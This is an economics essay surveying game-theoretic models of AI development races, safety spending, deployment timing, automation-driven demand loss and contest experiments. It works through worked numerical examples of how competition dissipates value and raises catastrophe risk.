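One of the earliest models of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Naudé and Dimitri summarise in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. The model also includes what *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as enmity, which is high when a team regards a rival's victory as little better than a disaster. Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and the leader's ability is 0.2 above the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can let it win and expect 0.5s, or cut its own safety to just under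 s − 0.2 and overtake. Overtaking is better for the runner-up whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader can't go higher without being overtaken, and the chance of a disaster is 60 percent.

Naudé and Dimitri's own model is about who takes part. A team that invests x₁ against a rival's x₂ wins with probability a·x₁ ÷ (b + x₁ + x₂), where a is its highest possible chance of winning and b reflects the difficulty of the research. This is Tullock's rule with R = 1, plus a chance that nobody succeeds. Each team maximises its chance of winning without expecting a loss, so it keeps investing until it expects only to break even. The team that can afford to invest most then drives out the rest. With a prize of 1, a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and a cost of 1 per unit invested, that team invests 0.6 for a 60 percent chance of winning, so it spends all its expected winnings even though no rival is active. A team that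 maximised profit instead would invest 0.2 and expect a profit of 0.2, and a slightly weaker team might then join. The model includes no hazard, so its conclusion that few teams will ever compete is reassuring only if having fewer competitors makes the race safer.

### Racing when success has a negative expected value

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe but delays its arrival.

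If an industry's total resources are fixed and more firms divide them, each firm puts a larger share of what it has into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. One likely reason is that a firm's safety work matters most if that firm builds the first AGI, and each firm is less likely to be first when there are more of them.

Below a critical number of firms, building AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it. Above that number the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. In a made-up example, AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A catastrophe is worth −300 to each firm, and the winner gets a prize worth 100 if there isn't one. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. A loser's is −90, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Each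 firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, winning is worth 70 more than losing.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms outside the market would suffer from a catastrophe too, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may be why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that delaying has no value as a hedge if the probability of ruin is the same whoever moves first.

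Two equally matched firms in the example each expect 35 − 90 = −55. Together they expect to lose 110, whereas dividing the prize safely would have given them a total of 100. D is therefore 210 percent, counting the expected losses from a catastrophe. A safe AGI may not have been possible, but the firms are still 110 worse off than they would be with no AGI at all. None of this would show in their accounts, because their resources are fixed and they spend the same amount whether it goes to speed or to safety.

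Over-dissipation begins before the critical number is reached. If the chance of a catastrophe were 15 percent, the winner would still expect to gain 85 − 45 = 40, but the loser would expect −45. Together they would expect −5, so D would already be 105 percent. At 25 percent, where the winner only breaks even, D is 175 percent. Once success has a negative expected value, D must be above 100 percent, since the losers do even worse than the winner.

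When firms get more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous. With more firms than that, AGI becomes more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

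A developer may race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the risk that its speed creates for them. Gan separates these two causes. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for research that makes their AI more capable. Each also uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

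A slower laboratory learns more about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer with dangerous systems in use. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk.

The laboratories compete for a commercial prize under Hirshleifer's difference rule, applied to arrival dates instead of efforts. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by eᵏ. Gan sets k at 0.075, so a laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

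To see what each cause contributes, suppose that one laboratory speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. Let i be the monthly discount rate, V the prize, and B what each laboratory is worth whether or not it wins. The laboratory gains in two ways, which as a fraction of its expected stake are worth

i + k(n − 1)V ÷ [n(V + nB)]

The first term is the value of getting paid a month sooner, and the second is the value of a better chance at the prize. The industry's hazard rises by only 1/n as much as it would if every laboratory sped up. The laboratory therefore agrees to a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by at least n times its gain:

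n·i + k(n − 1)V ÷ (V + nB)

A common rule for all laboratories would require a reduction of only i, because no laboratory gains on the others when all of them speed up. With n = 3, V = 3B and i at 0.25 percent, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.25 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from ignoring the risk to others, and 7.5 from the contest.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
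|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| They race but count all the hazard they add | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| A common rule binds them all | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so even the tiny research share under the common rule is enough to finish the job in less than six years.

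A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the reduction. But if the laboratories first start counting all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard from a common speed-up will speed up for a third of the gain it would otherwise require, including any gain from the contest.

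These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate what real laboratories are doing. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chooses k to produce that share, which attributes to the contest any speed the other causes don't explain.

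With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second and 44 percent on average. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the risk to others would be enough to push the laboratories past the assumed speed, so the contest would account for none of the gap. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

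Gan doesn't report a dissipation rate, but one can be calculated from the figures. Compared with the common rule, racing reduces the laboratories' combined expected value by about 111 percent of the prize in the main scenario and about 27 percent in the lower-risk scenario. The loss can exceed the prize because a catastrophe also destroys the laboratories' other value. Neither figure includes losses to anyone else.

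### Shared findings, lone restraint and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. They would advance together, so none could get ahead. One laboratory's research would bring everyone's arrival forward a little and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so each laboratory would face the same choice as the industry as a whole.

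Real open-source releases would slow the race less than they do in the model. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings.

Restraint by one laboratory also achieves little. If only one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop just over a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

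UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down if one firm convincingly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's model, when one competitor slows down slightly, rivals slow down too only if V/B is greater than n(n − 2). If it is smaller, they speed up. In the main scenario, V/B and n(n − 2) both equal 3, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

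The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026. The US president signed it together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
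- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before.

The audits could still lead laboratories to do more safety work. If all three had to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It wouldn't fall further because the laboratories would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4 percent. The model doesn't include the audits, so it can't show how many dangerous systems they would catch.

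### Deploying too early or too late

Catastrophes in these models are final. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead models harm that a firm can stop by withdrawing its system. This is closer to the position of firms that use AI, such as two insurers deciding when to let AI agents settle claims. A firm can either deploy at once, after which everyone learns whether its system is safe, or test privately for one period, which gives a less certain answer. An unsafe system harms the public, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market.

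Deploying early loses money on average in the first period, so if testing is reliable, both firms would earn more by waiting. But each may deploy early to win customers from the other. The expected loss a firm accepts by doing so is then a form of spending on the contest.

The temptation to rush is stronger when the firms' risks are correlated. An early lead takes customers from the rival only if both systems are safe, since a rival with an unsafe system wouldn't enter later anyway. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the risks are independent, both are safe 64 percent of the time. If the firms build on the same model and share all its faults, both are safe 80 percent of the time. Firms that rent AI from the same provider may therefore rush more than firms with separate systems.

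Similar risks can also make firms too slow to deploy. When private testing is unreliable, a firm learns more by watching a rival that has already deployed. Each may then wait for the other, even if their combined profit would be highest if both deployed at once.

Choi and colleagues find that as the probability that a system is unsafe rises, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too late. At still higher risk, neither firm deploys early, which is also best for their combined profit. In some cases, it is an equilibrium for both firms to rush and also for both to wait, and a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to.

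### Races between states

States may care who wins for reasons beyond the prize itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can choose a more capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

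A state that is far behind, or that could accept its rival's victory, doesn't gamble on cutting safety. The draft suggests that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. A hostile state that is behind but still capable is the most dangerous, because neglecting safety is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, the risk to both sides falls. This differs from contests with many battles, where a contestant that falls behind makes less effort and the leader can ease off. Here the laggard can cut safety instead of effort, and the leader may respond by taking more risks too.

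Better safety technology can also increase the total risk, since states may switch to a more capable and more dangerous version. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. Stafford and colleagues find that hostile states reach that level sooner, because they were already willing to deploy dangerous versions.

The danger also depends on what states know about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take greater risks the more they know about one another's abilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who also found that decisive races tend to be more dangerous, find that states compete harder when they discover they are closely matched but can be more careful when they discover a wide gap. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

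RAND has modelled states that weigh the advantage of reaching AGI first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. Its model suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Polborn found that two rivals take the greatest risk, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all find that danger grows with the number of competitors. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause the catastrophe. Polborn's example of a prize worth a tenth of the loss makes this easy to test. With R = 1, changing only the source of the catastrophe gives these probabilities:

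| What can cause a catastrophe | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system with the most autonomy | 2.3 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Only the winner's system | 4.3 percent | 5.7 percent | 6.8 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Any player's system, independently | 4.6 percent | 6.2 percent | 7.5 percent | 8.5 percent |

The first case is Polborn's own, in which a larger field makes each player more careful. In the second, a player's own carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins. With ten players that happens a tenth of the time, so each has less reason to be careful. The odds of a catastrophe are then

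P ÷ (1 − P) = R·V(n − 1) ÷ [n(1 + V)]

which rise with n. In the third case, each player becomes more careful as others join, but not by enough to offset the additional systems.

The model by Armstrong and his co-authors belongs to the second case. In it, danger grows with the number of teams for a further reason, which is that the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and leads are usually smaller in a larger field. If abilities are drawn uniformly from a range, the best team's average lead over the second-best is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

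The fixed pool of resources also matters in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A new firm adds nothing to the pool, so every firm has less to use for safety. If new firms brought their own computing power and researchers, splitting up the industry would not by itself leave each firm with fewer resources.

Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power but that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. Each laboratory is then responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and has less reason to slow down. Two laboratories spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard instead, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories, and each may slow down as more join. The total risk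 still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

Naudé and Dimitri give a reason not to count every potential rival. In their model, weaker teams stay out of the race and don't affect it, however many there are.

For firms that use AI, the answer depends on how their errors are related. If thousands of firms use systems that make separate mistakes, they resemble the third case, in which each firm may be fairly careful while the total risk is high. If they all rent the same model, it may become unsafe at the same level of autonomy for every firm. That is closer to the first case, in which the danger depends mainly on the firm that gives its system the most autonomy.

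## Prizes that grow or shrink with total effort

Much of the work that rival firms hand to AI systems is useful. Sales agents find customers who had no insurance, and research agents produce results that other laboratories can build on. If everyone's effort adds to the prize, the prize isn't fixed, and the argument's first premise fails.

Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, proved that contestants always spend too much under Tullock's rule with R = 1, even when their effort enlarges the prize. Some of that increase goes to rivals, which on its own would lead each contestant to spend too little. But effort also takes winnings from those rivals, which encourages too much spending, and this effect is always larger.

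### Why contestants still spend too much

Suppose two insurers introduce a new kind of policy and use AI agents to find buyers for it. If they spend a total of X million dollars, the policy earns V(X) = 20√X million dollars before subtracting that spending. Each insurer's share of the customers equals its share of the total spending.

Together they would do best to spend $100 million. The policy would then earn $200 million, leaving $100 million after spending, and a further dollar of spending would bring in less than a dollar. But if each spends $50 million, either one can gain by spending more. If the insurer spends an extra $1 million, the policy earns about $1 million more, so the amount left after spending stays at about $100 million. The insurer's share of that amount rises by half a percentage point, worth $0.5 million.

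With n contestants, spending stops rising when

(1/n)·V′(X) + [(n − 1)/n]·V(X)/X = 1

V′(X) is the amount the last dollar of spending adds to the prize, and V(X)/X is the average prize per dollar spent. A firm with no rivals considers only V′(X) and spends the efficient amount. Firms with many rivals respond almost entirely to V(X)/X, so they keep spending until the prize barely covers their costs. Whenever returns diminish, V(X)/X is higher than V′(X), so contestants spend more than the efficient amount.

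The two insurers spend 225 in total and earn 300, so they keep 75 of the 100 they could have had. Five insurers would keep 36, and ten would keep 19.

Chung also found that contestants spend too little, rather than too much, if R is low enough, because extra effort then wins so few customers from rivals. This happens when R is below the efficient spending divided by the prize it produces, which is 100/200 = 0.5 here. With R = 0.25, the two insurers would spend only 56 and keep 94. With R = 1.5, they would spend 400 to earn 400, whereas two contestants for a fixed prize don't use up the whole prize until R reaches 2.

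### How to measure dissipation when effort is productive

The two insurers with R = 1 spend 75 percent of what they earn, but most of that spending isn't waste, because without it there would be no customers. Chung therefore compares what contestants keep with the most they could have kept:

D = (largest possible V(X) − X, minus the actual V(X) − X) ÷ largest possible V(X) − X

For the insurers, that is (100 − 75)/100, or 25 percent. When the prize is fixed, the best total effort is zero and the most that contestants could keep is V, so the formula gives the same D as before.

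Chung's measure doesn't show whether the insurers would have been better off without any contest. In the example they must be, since a market that starts with no customers is worth nothing until somebody spends money on it. Suppose instead that they already have customers worth V₀, whom they would divide equally if neither spent anything. The agents can still bring in new customers, but they can also take existing ones from the other insurer. The prize is now V₀ + 20√X:

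| V₀ | Total spending | Prize | Left after spending | Spending ÷ prize | Chung's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 300 | 75 | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 108 | 324 | 468 | 144 | 69 percent | 31 percent |
| 200 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 500 | 625 | 1,000 | 375 | 62.5 percent | 37.5 percent |

With V₀ = 108, the contest leaves the insurers with 144, so each is 18 better off than if neither had spent anything. With V₀ = 500, they keep only 375, and each is 62.5 worse off. The contest helps them when

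V(X) − V(0) > X

that is, when the prize grows by more than they spend. For two insurers with these returns, this is true if V₀ is below 200. For three, the limit is 100. AI delegation is therefore more likely to pay off for a few firms opening a new market than for many firms in an old one. Spending as a share of the prize gives the wrong impression here, because it is highest in the market where the contest does the most good.

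Effort can also be productive without being worth its cost. Suppose the prize starts at 100, and every dollar of effort adds 50 cents to it. Two contestants with R = 1 then spend 50 each instead of 25. The prize grows to 150, and together they keep 50 after subtracting what they spent, the same as if their effort had added nothing to the prize. Getting back half of every dollar has the same effect as halving the cost of effort, and equal contestants spend all of that saving on more effort.

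Other people may still gain. Scientists who apply for grants recover some of their effort if planning a proposal also advances their research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) models this case and includes benefits to other people. If those benefits are large enough, tougher competition makes a grant contest more productive.

Chung's measure leaves out such benefits, as well as harm to others, because it counts only what the contestants keep. One of Chung's examples is an industry whose firms each lobby for tariffs, with the level of protection depending on their total effort. The prize grows, but buyers pay for it through higher prices. D could be low in that contest even though buyers are worse off.

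### When automation shrinks what firms can earn

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which firms that replace workers with AI reduce the spending all the firms depend on, because workers are also customers.

In one of their numerical examples, a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 in pay through a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Seven firms make equal amounts of the same product and share total sales equally. The firm that automates the task therefore saves $70 and loses only $5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other $30.

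Automation also gets harder as a firm moves on to less suitable tasks. Let x be the fraction of tasks a firm automates, s the saving per task, ℓ the sales lost per task, and k the rate at which the cost of integrating the next task rises. Each firm automates until

x = (s − ℓ/n) ÷ k

whereas the firms' combined profit is highest at x = (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/n)/k, which grows with the number of firms. With k = $100, the example gives:

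| Firms | Tasks automated | Profit gain per 100 tasks | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 percent | $613 | None |
| 2 | 52.5 percent | $459 | 25 percent |
| 7 | 65 percent | $163 | 73 percent |
| Very many | 70 percent | Almost none | Almost 100 percent |

A single firm bears all the lost sales and stops automating at the right point. A very large number of firms would lose the whole gain from automation, because the saving per task is exactly twice the lost sales. If the saving were smaller, they would end up with lower profits than before AI.

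The number of firms can also determine whether automation happens at all. Suppose AI costs $90 per task instead of $30 and integration is free. With three firms, automating a task saves a firm $10 but costs it $11.67 in sales, so none of them automates. With four, the firm's share of the lost sales is only $8.75, so they all automate everything. Each firm then saves $10 but loses $35 in sales per task, which leaves both the firms and the workers worse off.

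### Why the proposed remedy is a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by whether they change a firm's incentive to automate one more task. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so firms automate just as much. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of every possible profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

Retraining helps because workers who find good new jobs keep spending, but it removes the problem only if they recover all their lost pay. Giving workers a share of profits also returns some spending to the industry, though part of the money always goes elsewhere. If only some firms make an agreement, they take one another's losses into account but ignore everyone else's. An agreement among all firms would work if they could observe one another's automation and enforce limits on it, but the model assumes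 they can't.

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/n) on each automated task makes a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates that task. With seven firms, the tax is $30 per task, and each firm automates 35 percent of its tasks, which maximizes their combined profit.

The claim that only a tax would work is too strong once policies beyond the six compared are considered. A subsidy of $30 for every task left to a worker would change the firms' choice by as much as the tax, provided that paying for it didn't affect sales. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) recommends employment subsidies for a similar problem in a model of the whole economy. The case for a tax on automation also disappears if AI becomes so cheap that replacing every worker maximises combined profit. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a basic income paid for by a tax on profits.

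### How the layoff trap differs from a Tullock contest

In the basic model, each firm gets an equal share of sales however much it automates, so there is no contest success function. A firm that automates harms its rivals by reducing total sales, whereas a contestant for a fixed prize harms them by taking a larger share of it. Automation also lowers the firm's own costs, so even a firm with no rivals would automate to some extent.

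Under Tullock's rule, a contestant's best effort depends on how hard the others try, but in the layoff model a firm's best rate of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that learned its rivals planned to hold back would still automate at the same rate.

A contest appears when AI also makes each task more productive. Firms then divide sales in proportion to their output, which is Tullock's rule with R = 1 and output as the effort. Each automates further to gain market share, but because they all do, none gains any. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect. Because of this extra automation, a tax equal to the lost sales would be too low.

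### Does the lost demand really disappear?

The model depends on the assumption that money saved on wages doesn't return to the industry as spending. In the example, workers spend half of their income on the product they make, but an insurer's clerks probably spend a few percent of theirs on insurance. At 2 percent, automating a task would cost the industry $1.40 in sales instead of $35, and the firms would automate only slightly too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. That is true, but a model of the whole economy also has to count what owners and AI providers do with the money they gain.

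If owners spent half of their profits on the industry's product, seven firms would automate only as much as four do in the basic model. If owners save the money instead, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and invest the extra savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in an economy without frictions, the lost demand only moves elsewhere and there is no case for their tax. They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero, or if laid-off workers can't borrow against future earnings.

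Fornaro and Wolf find that automation can cause a slump by moving income from workers to owners, who spend less of it, but that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by keeping employment full. The bank may have to accept higher inflation at first, and later it may be unable to cut interest rates far enough.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, calculated what would cause demand to collapse. In one example, output falls by almost half, but only if labour's share of income drops from 60 to 5 percent, owners want to consume little more than they already do, and their savings fund no investment. Imas thinks such conditions are too extreme to be likely, because people invent new things to buy and governments would step in. He still expects weaker demand to hold back growth.

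In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) lets prices adjust freely and finds that automation can raise or lower consumption. It is more likely to raise consumption when productivity gains are large and many households own a share of them. Rough indicators put the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes.

Automation may not be every firm's best choice either. In Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms that keep a human team earn more from each extra customer but must pay the team even when business is slow. A team is therefore worth its cost only if other firms keep their workers too, which keeps local demand high. The same town could settle into either pattern, and temporary employment support might move it from the worse one to the better one. The lost income here only has to leave the local market,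 which is easier to believe than income vanishing from the economy.

Speed matters because workers who lose their jobs gradually have more time to find new ones. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes Anil Kashyap's objection that large organisations can't change nearly as fast as a widely read scenario of this kind assumes. Fortune (2026) cites an April report by the Yale Budget Lab that found the American labour market largely stable. It also cites Stanford research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement hasn't reached the scale their model requires. If it does, they would expect profits to fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small firms.

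### The doubling test

A firm can tell which kind of contest it is in by asking whether the total they share would change if the firm and all its rivals doubled their delegation to AI, and who would receive the difference.

| What the rivals do more of | The total they share | Who receives the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Polish bids for one road contract | Stays the same | There is none |
| Give customers better service at a regulated price | Stays the same | Customers get the better service |
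| Find customers who had no insurance | Grows | The insurers, and customers who value the cover |
| Lobby for a tariff | Grows | The industry, at buyers' expense |
| Replace workers who buy the industry's product | Shrinks | Owners and AI providers, who spend or save it elsewhere |

If doubling their spending leaves the contestants' combined earnings before expenses unchanged, the fixed-prize results apply to them, even if customers gain. If those earnings grow, the increase still has to be compared with the cost of doubling. The two insurers with V₀ = 500 spend 625 between them. Doubling that would cost another 625 and raise their combined earnings by only 207. If they had been spending 25, doubling it would have cost another 25 and raised earnings by 41.

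## Who does the bidding: people, hired agents and AI systems

The dissipation rates so far assume that contestants work out their best effort and then choose it, but people often don't. The experiment by Millner and Pratt (1989) was the first laboratory test of Tullock's rule. Pairs competing for $8 spent less than the equilibrium amount in the decisive contest (R = 3) and more than that amount in the noisy one (R = 1). With R = 1, each person would have spent $2 in equilibrium, for a D of 50 percent, but D was 56 percent.

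Most later experiments used R = 1 and found much more overspending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 of them. People spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28, and the median excess was 72 percent. An excess of that size raises D from 50 to 86 percent with two contestants, and from 67 to 115 percent with three.

In several of the experiments, people lost money on average. The proof that average spending can't exceed the prize assumes that contestants would rather spend nothing than compete at an expected loss, but these people kept competing.

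Overspending also grows with the number of contestants. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2012), whose results convert to these dissipation rates:

| Contestants | D in equilibrium | Excess spending | D in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 30 percent | 65 percent |
| 4 | 75 percent | 61 percent | 121 percent |
| 9 | 89 percent | 230 percent | 293 percent |

### Why people overspend

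One explanation is that people make mistakes and have more room to spend too much than too little. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where each person should spend 22.5. People who had 60 to spend averaged 29.3, and people who had 40 averaged 21.0. Both budgets were large enough to spend 22.5, so a contestant who calculated correctly would have spent the same amount with either. Someone choosing at random would spend half the budget on average, 30 or 20, which is close to what people spent. The smaller budget lowered D from 98 to 70 percent. Sheremeta cautions that it also made people poorer, which may have changed what they were willing to spend.

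Mistakes would also explain why larger contests are more wasteful. For a prize of 100, the equilibrium spending per contestant falls from 25 with two contestants to about 10 with nine. If budgets stay the same, a contestant who picks an amount at random therefore exceeds the equilibrium by more, on average, in the larger contest.

Such mistakes can cost the person who makes them little. If a rival spends 25 on a prize of 100, a contestant who spends 35 instead of 25 loses only 1.7 on average, and so has little reason to learn to do better. The rival loses much more, because its chance of winning falls from 50 to 42 percent.

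Wrong guesses about a rival's spending can't explain overspending between two equal contestants. A contestant who expects the rival to spend either 16 or 36 does best to spend 24, and any guess other than 25 leads to spending below 25. Sheremeta adds that people overspend even when they see the rival's effort before choosing their own.

Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to compete for a prize of zero. More than 40 percent of them paid to do so, and they tended to have spent more on the real prizes. If winning is worth w to contestants, they behave as if a prize of V were worth V + w. For the enjoyment of winning to explain the median excess by itself, w would have to be 72 percent of V.

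Overconfidence can raise or lower total spending, depending on the number of contestants. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study contestants who overestimate what their effort achieves. Suppose R = 1 and every contestant believes that its own effort counts double. Two such contestants together spend 44 percent of the prize instead of 50, because each thinks it is far enough ahead to relax. Ten spend 149 percent instead of 90, because each thinks it has a real chance against the field. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always attracts more entrants. If many firms each believe they have an unusually good AI system, they could therefore spend more in total than the prize is worth, even if every firm calculates correctly from that belief.

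### An experiment on safety in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), contestants took risks rather than spending money as in the earlier experiments. Two people raced to develop AI, and in each round both chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, which could happen only if the player won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

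Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. They found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either.

This matters for dissipation because the theory assumes that contestants use less autonomy when each unit of it carries a larger expected loss. In the earlier contest with private risk, this reduction keeps each firm's expected loss at 25. If the expected loss per unit rose by half and the firms ignored the change, as people ignored the step from 60 to 90 percent, each firm's expected loss would rise to 37.5 and D would rise from 50 to 75 percent.

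The course of the race did predict unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which they planned only after their predictions had failed. In their fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds by about a third.

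The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each person's first-round choice. It also seems to vanish or reverse after a player's own unsafe choice. The response to the opponent's choices is much more robust, and it is enough to make risk-taking spread, because one player's unsafe choice makes the other's next choice more likely to be unsafe, which in turn makes the first player more likely to choose unsafely again.

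Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. When the maximum risk is low, players who are always unsafe do best. At the middle level, players who start unsafe and then copy their opponent do best, and at the highest level, those who start safe and then copy do best. The model fits the data best with a lot of random behaviour added, so it supports the general pattern more than any exact strategy.

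### Hiring an agent for a share of the prize

Contestants often pay someone else to compete for them, such as a lawyer or a bid consultant. Two standard treatments are Baik and Kim's *Delegation in Contests* (1997) and Wärneryd's *In Defense of Lawyers* (2000). Wärneryd argues that hiring agents can benefit both sides because the agents try less hard.

Suppose each of the two road firms hires a consultant, who bears the cost of the effort and receives a share b of the prize V if the bid wins. The firm can't pay for effort directly because it can't observe it. Each consultant competes for only bV, so they make less effort than a firm competing for V would.

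A larger share makes the consultant try harder but leaves the firm with less. With R = 1, the consultants' chances of winning are in proportion to their shares, so firm 1 expects

V(1 − b₁)·b₁ ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Two equal firms each offer their consultant one third. With V = 100, each consultant spends 8.3 on effort, and each firm expects 33.3 instead of the 25 it would earn if both firms did their own bidding. Together the firms pay an average of 33.3 in fees, so D falls from 50 to 33 percent. Half of the fees cover the consultants' effort, and the rest is their profit.

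Neither firm would choose this arrangement if it could do its own bidding, however:

| | Rival bids for itself | Rival hires a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bids for itself | 25 | 50 |
| Firm hires a consultant | 17.2 | 33.3 |

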